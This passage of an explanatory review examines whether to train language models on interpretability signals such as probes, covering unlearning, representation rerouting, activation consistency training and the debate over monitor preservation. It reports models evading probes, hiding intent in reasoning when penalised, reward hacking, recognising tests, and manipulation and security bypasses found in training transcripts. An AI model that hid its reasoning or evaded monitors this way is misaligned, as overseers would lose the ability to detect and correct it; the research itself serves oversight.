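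*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why the change is so easy to reverse. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, and the paper argues that later training easily undoes changes along them. RMU's gradient is proportional to h − cu, and h lies largely along those directions, so much of the change does too. The paper's variant first removes the main directions from h, so that the input-dependent part of the gradient acts only along the minor ones.

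RMU is more robust when people only question the model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tested unlearned models with adversarial questions. A Llama 3 8B model treated with RMU scored at most 28% on the material it was meant to forget, while the score for another method rose to 60%. The methods had scored similarly on plain questions.

But that robustness came with heavy damage. The same Llama model's MMLU score fell from 60% to 40%, and it scored 26% on a set of harmless questions close to the forgotten material, although the original model had answered them all correctly. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such damage to RMU disturbing activations regardless of the features they carry, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge may share features.

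### Turning harmful activations away from their old direction

Representation rerouting grew out of RMU and targets harmful replies in general. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, found the random target neither necessary nor ideal. They trained the activations on harmful text to be at right angles to the original model's:

> rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text
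>
> retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖ on ordinary text

An activation of (4, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0 with an original activation of (3, 4), so it satisfies the rerouting loss. During training, the weight on this loss falls by half, while the weight on the retain loss rises from zero to the same value.

Zou and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests, both with no attack and under nine kinds of attack not used in training. Training lowered the average compliance rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores for ordinary conversation hardly changed, going from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. An earlier defence, which trained Mistral on attacks, left compliance at 31.7% and lowered the conversation score to 6.00.

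A quarter turn like the one from (3, 4) to (4, −3) is a re-encoding that later layers could learn to undo. This training doesn't encourage them to, because no part of the loss rewards predicting harmful text. In Wehner and Fritz's penalty experiment, by contrast, the model also had to predict toxic comments. So rerouting seems to avoid being undone mainly because no other part of the loss opposes it, and it would have this advantage even if the loss used a probe.

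The advantage may not last after training ends. Fine-tuning on harmful text would supply the missing reward, and Zou and colleagues trained only small add-on weights and left the original weights unchanged. These results show that the model became much harder to misuse through its inputs, but not that it lost the ability to write harmful text.

Rerouting could also disable an existing monitor, even if training never penalises a monitor. It moves the activations on harmful text, so a probe fitted to the old activations may no longer work. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) treats the rerouting loss as a form of contrastive learning and proposes a loss that also keeps harmful and harmless activations apart. That separation might make a new probe easier to fit, even if the old one fails.

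### Copying the activations from a plainer prompt

A model may answer a question correctly but give in when the user adds a wrong opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to have the same activations with and without the opinion, a method they call activation consistency training:

> loss = average of ‖h(prompt with opinion) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

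The average covers every layer, but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. A good solution exists in this case because the original model already produces the target activations when it reads the plain prompt.

Before any training, Irpan and colleagues recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a prompt without the opinion and copied them into the model as it processed the same prompt with the opinion included. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at a single layer gave 65%, and training the model to produce these activations gave 64%. The trained model falls short of 86% partly because the copying covered the whole prompt, while training leaves the words of the opinion untouched, so the model can still use them when it replies.

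Training the model on its own answers to the plain prompts reduced sycophancy as well as training on activations did. It worked far better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded after training on answers, compared with 38.1% after training on activations. Training on activations reduced helpfulness less, and the model answered 88% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 76% after training on answers.

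The two methods changed the models' activations differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers moved the two prompts' activations further apart, while training on activations barely lowered the loss on the answers. Two models can therefore be about equally good at resisting a user's opinion and still have quite different activations.

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the new activations cause the better answers. They used questions on which the original Gemma 3 4B gave the user's wrong answer and an activation-trained model gave the right one. Copying one middle-layer activation from the trained model into the original recovered 78% of the gain in accuracy. Blocking the change at a middle layer removed nearly all of its effect, which is less surprising because later layers depend on the middle layers' output.

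Activation training backfired on a problem that arose in the model's replies rather than in the prompt. Gemma models can write increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. All three activation methods that Gautam and colleagues tried made this worse in Gemma 3 27B, while training on calm replies almost eliminated it. The training target also has to be good. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request.

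### Training a probe and a model together

The last method passes a gradient through a probe but rewards accurate detection instead of a low score. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a linear probe to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the layers below the probe, at the same time:

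> loss = (1 − λ) × probe's error + λ × penalty for changing the model

As with GoogLeNet's extra classifiers, the probe and the layers below it share an objective. The model can lower the probe's error only by making invented details easier to tell from real ones. This worked, but without a penalty it harmed the model's general ability:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's AUC | MMLU | Replies preferred to the original's |
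|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 0.854 | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Probe and adapter, no penalty | 0.894 | 63.4% | 35.9% |
| Probe and adapter, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.890 | 71.2% | 52.8% |

The KL penalty preserved about 90% of the gain in AUC and avoided the damage, so most of the improvement in readability required hardly any change in what the model writes.

Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models trained with a much weaker penalty had also become more cautious, although the probe's loss didn't target caution. Asked to solve an anagram, the original Llama 3.3 70B confidently answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which doesn't fit the letters, while the version with the adapter responded that it couldn't find the answer. In another case, both versions named the wrong referee, but the one with the adapter added that it couldn't confirm the name.

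This happened only when the probe read the last layer, not a slightly earlier one. A possible reason is that the last layer's activations directly determine the next word, so a change there that marks a detail as invented could also make words such as "unfortunately" more likely.

The evidence that the models became more cautious is a handful of examples, and not all of them show fewer invented claims. When asked about collagen for arthritis, a smaller model with an adapter still cited specific studies, then wrote in its reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues did not count false claims with and without the adapter. In the 8B model, a similarly weak penalty with the probe at a slightly lower layer also made replies much less popular (34% against the original's 50%), so the caution may come with a general loss of quality.

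## Should developers train on interpretability signals?

Developers can train a model on a probe's score, or they can keep the probe out of training and use it to check the finished model. Critics say that training on the score ruins the probe as a check, and that developers may soon rely on such checks. Defenders reply that the damage depends on how the training uses the score and on what other checks remain.

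### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022, in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In the same list, he also warned that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people. On that view, developers who lose the internal evidence can't rely on the AI's behaviour instead.

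*The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, turns the objection into a rule that developers should train a model only on its outputs, not on the techniques they use to analyse how it produces them. If they train on a technique, he argues, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer tell what the model is doing when they most need to know.

The worry is about training on detectors of bad behaviour, whose errors may benefit the model. Taken literally, the rule would also cover GoogLeNet's extra classifiers and intermediate CTC, since both train on how a network reaches its answer, but nobody in this dispute objects to those.

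Yudkowsky says "partly" without giving proportions. Mowshowitz's rule assumes that training on a probe usually teaches the model to evade it, but the experiments in earlier sections don't support that as a general prediction. In some, the model evaded the probe, while in others its behaviour improved and the probe kept working. The rule makes more sense as a precaution, because a developer who watches only the probe used in training can't tell these outcomes apart. Following it doesn't guarantee a working probe, though, since ordinary training also makes probes drift.

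*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that when the probe's score is used only as a reward, training should reinforce many more honest replies than undetected cheats. Suppose a model writes 32 replies, 16 of them cheats, and an accurate probe misses one cheat. Training then reinforces the 16 honest replies and that one cheat.

This is right about the start of training, but the proportions can change later. As a simple model, suppose each round multiplies the share of each kind of reply by e^reward and rescales the shares to add up to 1. If honest replies and undetected cheats earn the same reward, honest replies continue to outnumber undetected cheats by 16 to 1. If an undetected cheat always earns 1, while honest attempts sometimes fail and average 0.5, each round multiplies the ratio of undetected cheats to honest replies by e^0.5, or about 1.65. After ten rounds, the ratio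 has grown by a factor of about 148, and about 90% of replies are undetected cheats. An accurate probe delays this outcome, but preventing it requires honest replies to earn about as much as undetected cheats.

### Penalties on written reasoning

The nearest case that developers have observed in frontier models involves the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. A second model can read this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" in the text didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide their intent. OpenAI recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning.

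Activations should be somewhat harder to spoil than written reasoning. A penalty on written reasoning acts on the probability of each word, so reinforcement learning can directly teach a model to leave a sentence out, whereas a reward computed from a probe changes the activations only indirectly. Hidden steps may also be easier to recover from activations. If a model can do a step without writing it down, the step may disappear from the text, and even a better monitor couldn't find it there. But if the step still affects the answer, it must be somewhere in the activations, so a new probe might find it even if it has moved to a different direction.

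That advantage doesn't help when the model evades the probe through its wording, as the models trained with a lie detector did. Wording that causes a probe to classify a lie as truthful may also mislead a person.

Training on written reasoning can also make it more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning that carries more information about the model's own output. They use no monitor or labels, so the reward never depends on a detector's output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The reward can't by itself guarantee plain language, because text can be informative without being readable, as the earlier example of encrypted text showed. Still, Mowshowitz's rule would forbid the method even though its reward doesn't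 favour hiding anything.

### Is the research itself a mistake?

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in February 2026 that it is reasonable to research training on internals, but he did not claim that companies should already do it. He argued that all training optimises some proxy, and he thinks internals could help developers specify things they can't specify through outputs. For example, a model may behave well for the right reasons or only because it has recognised a test, and its replies could be identical in both cases.

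Nanda also questioned how much the ban protects. That depends on how valuable interpretability is as an independent test, and he said that he trusted no existing lie detector and that companies' use of interpretability to check new models was still experimental.

Critics answered that companies won't wait for proof of safety, and will use a method if it seems to stop cheating and nobody has shown that it hides cheating. Nanda replied that showing obfuscation is the easy part and that other researchers could do it. The studies in earlier sections support him for small open models. To test a company's own model, though, outsiders would need access to its activations, and probably also to a version trained without the probe for comparison.

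Nanda thought the engineering would also hold companies back, because changing a large training system is risky. A critic pointed out that reinforcement learning allows a simpler method, in which developers run each finished reply through the model again, apply the probe and add its score to the reward. Nanda conceded this would be only "fairly annoying". This method is also less dangerous, because no gradient passes through the probe.

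One of his predictions has some evidence against it. He expected that refitting a probe every hundred steps or so would make a method more effective but also produce models that no probe can read. The language models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* remained readable to new probes despite such refitting, although Fel and colleagues' image model came closer to his prediction. The experiments were short, and longer training could do more damage.

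### Keeping rewards away from beliefs

Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models. But Byrnes thinks a differently built system might escape the problem, and he bases this idea on human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes argues that something in the brain must therefore read a belief and turn it into a reward, much as a probe does in a training loop. Yet people don't usually respond by learning to believe that the friend is fine.

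He attributes this to the brain updating beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions are wrong, while rewards change desires, which he treats as a linear function that scores each thought or plan. The reward depends on the beliefs but doesn't adjust them directly, so it doesn't push them into a form that the reader would miss. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights determine what the model represents and what it tends to do, and training on a reward changes them all.

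In a correction dated 13 February, Byrnes noted a gap in this argument. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving someone, and only one triggers the probe. If the system happens to try the other, the reward makes that plan more common, even though separate updating didn't create it. The system could also reach such a plan gradually, through plans that partly evade the probe. In the earlier derivation, separation removes the activation term and should also prevent reward updates from shifting the activations as a side effect, but it leaves the sampling term in place.

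People sometimes evade the signal as well, in a way that is close to obfuscation. Byrnes describes people who find certain social reactions overwhelming and learn to direct their attention to avoid triggering them, while still understanding that someone is angry.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as in *Features as Rewards*, partly meets Byrnes's condition, because training can't alter the activations the probe reads. But a person acts on their own beliefs, which keep improving as the world corrects them. The frozen copy learns nothing new and receives only the text the trained model writes. If the trained model has learned a fact that the copy lacks, it could write something false about that fact without causing unusual activations in the copy.

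A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested imitating the separation with gradient routing, which restricts each kind of update to chosen weights. Rewards based on interpretability signals would then change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a routing method called GRAFT in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects cheating, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of weights, which the developers remove after training. Removing these weights could also prevent cheats that the monitor missed. One likely reason is that the removable weights learn a general habit of cheating, which leaves less for the rest of the model to learn. GRAFT doesn't penalize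 detected cheating, so evading the monitor earns no extra reward. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on small models with simple monitors, which read the model's text rather than its activations.

### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, wants to go further than rewards and control what a model learns from each example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) illustrates this with text that does basic maths in pirate speech. A model trained on it gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire calculates how much the training update favours each labelled feature in the activations:

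> score = average over tokens of (feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient))

If a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 3, and the gradient is (−1, 0.5), the score for that token is 3 × (−0.6 + 0.4) = −0.6. The negative sign means a stronger feature would lower the loss, so training tends to strengthen it. A developer could read the features' labels and choose which to keep, for example by keeping features for maths and rejecting those for pirate speech.

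Goodfire concedes that deleting the directions for pirate style from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to express the style, and that simply passing gradients through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. Its principle is "not fighting backprop", which means giving gradient descent an acceptable alternative instead of just blocking it. Goodfire's essay mentions CAFT, preventative steering and gradient routing as inspirations.

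The loss determines whether a model can do well in training without learning the unwanted trait. A model trained to predict pirate text word for word can't do so just by getting better at maths. If training blocks one way of producing the pirate words, the loss still pushes the model towards another. Preventative steering avoids this by adding the trait to the model's activations during training, which removes the error that would have taught it. Rewarding only correct answers would also avoid it, because a correct answer gets the same reward in any style.

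Critics object that developers can block only the features they have found and labelled correctly, so training pressure moves to the features they missed. This is a real problem, but it doesn't mean developers have to find every feature. The earlier calculation with the narrow coding habit showed that missing a weak direction matters much less when the model has an easier alternative.

The dispute resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, its platform for training language models, with feature rewards as a demonstration. Some commentators wanted to replace the ban with a requirement that developers be able to explain, before training on a signal, why the signal is harder to change than the behaviour. A linear probe for shutdown avoidance would probably fail that test. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so the pressure to keep the behaviour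 could be strong, while the probe reads only a single direction, which may be easier to change. Training early against a shortcut that the model can easily do without has a better chance of passing.

### Keeping a measure in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks instead that developers must reserve some way of checking the model, and must not train on that check or anything remotely similar to it. This rule allows training on some internals as long as another measure remains for validation. It also applies to outputs, because a developer who trained on every available behavioural test would have no behavioural check left.

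Goodfire suggests using different interpretability tools for training and for testing. Methods used in training have to run constantly, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A finished model needs thorough testing only once, so developers could reserve slower methods for that, including AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Goodfire acknowledges that many tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent things, so if one fails on a representation, the others may too.

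A reserve monitor is much less useful after training if it tends to miss the same cheats as the training monitor. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of cheats before training. If their errors are independent, the reserve monitor also misses 10% of the cheats that the training monitor misses. If their errors overlap, it might miss 80% of those and only about 2% of the rest. If training then removes every cheat that the training monitor catches, the reserve monitor catches 90% of the remaining cheats in the independent case but only 20% in the overlapping case, even though its overall miss rate before training was 10% in both.

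Developers should therefore measure how well the reserve monitor catches the cheats that the training monitor misses, not how well it catches all cheats. Even that measurement may overestimate how well the reserve monitor will work, because training can produce new kinds of cheating and related monitors can fail together, as Wong and colleagues' language model judges did.

A reserve measure is still under some selection pressure even if no gradient or reward uses it. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* imagines a company that trains new models until one passes a test. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of producing an aligned model, a 45% chance of producing a misaligned one that the test catches, and a 5% chance of producing a misaligned one that it misses. The model that finally passes has about a 9% chance (0.05 / 0.55) of being misaligned.

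Training on the test is better than filtering with it only if training leaves less than a 9% chance of undetected misalignment. Training could achieve this by turning many of the 45% into aligned models, but it could do worse than filtering if it turns them into misaligned models that pass. Filtering has one safeguard that training lacks, because each new attempt starts afresh instead of building on what the previous one learned about evading the test.

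### What the companies say they do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say much more about using interpretability to check models than about training on it. None of them seems to have said publicly whether it uses probe scores to train its released models. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that he would be very surprised to see internals used in frontier training soon. This is the closest thing to an answer for Google DeepMind, but it is his own expectation rather than company policy.

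Anthropic has described several ways of using a model's internals to check it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated search of transcripts from reinforcement learning. The search flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of cases, and found episodes of manipulation and of bypassing security. These uses make Nanda's doubts about interpretability as a test less persuasive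 than they were in February.

Such checks may soon matter more. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) warns that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

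OpenAI expects the same trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what their written reasoning shows. Pachocki and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor. They say that OpenAI could also monitor actions or activations, and that so far it has relied on written reasoning as well.

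If they are right, spoiling an internal monitor will do more harm than it does now. Suppose a text monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and a probe catches 60% of what remains, so that together they miss 4%. Losing the probe raises that to 10%. If the text monitor's rate falls to 50%, the pair misses 20%, and losing the probe raises that to 50%. Such a decline would also strengthen the argument for training on internals, because rewards based on text can't target misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the text.

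A company that decides to keep a signal out of training may still fail to do so. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the written reasoning of several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, to the oversight signal during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had affected fewer episodes for Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding it. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, but there the cause seems to be that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid such training.

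Probes could also become part of training without anyone noticing. A probe that flags transcripts for people to read only measures the model, but it becomes a training signal once someone uses its flags to choose which transcripts the model learns from.
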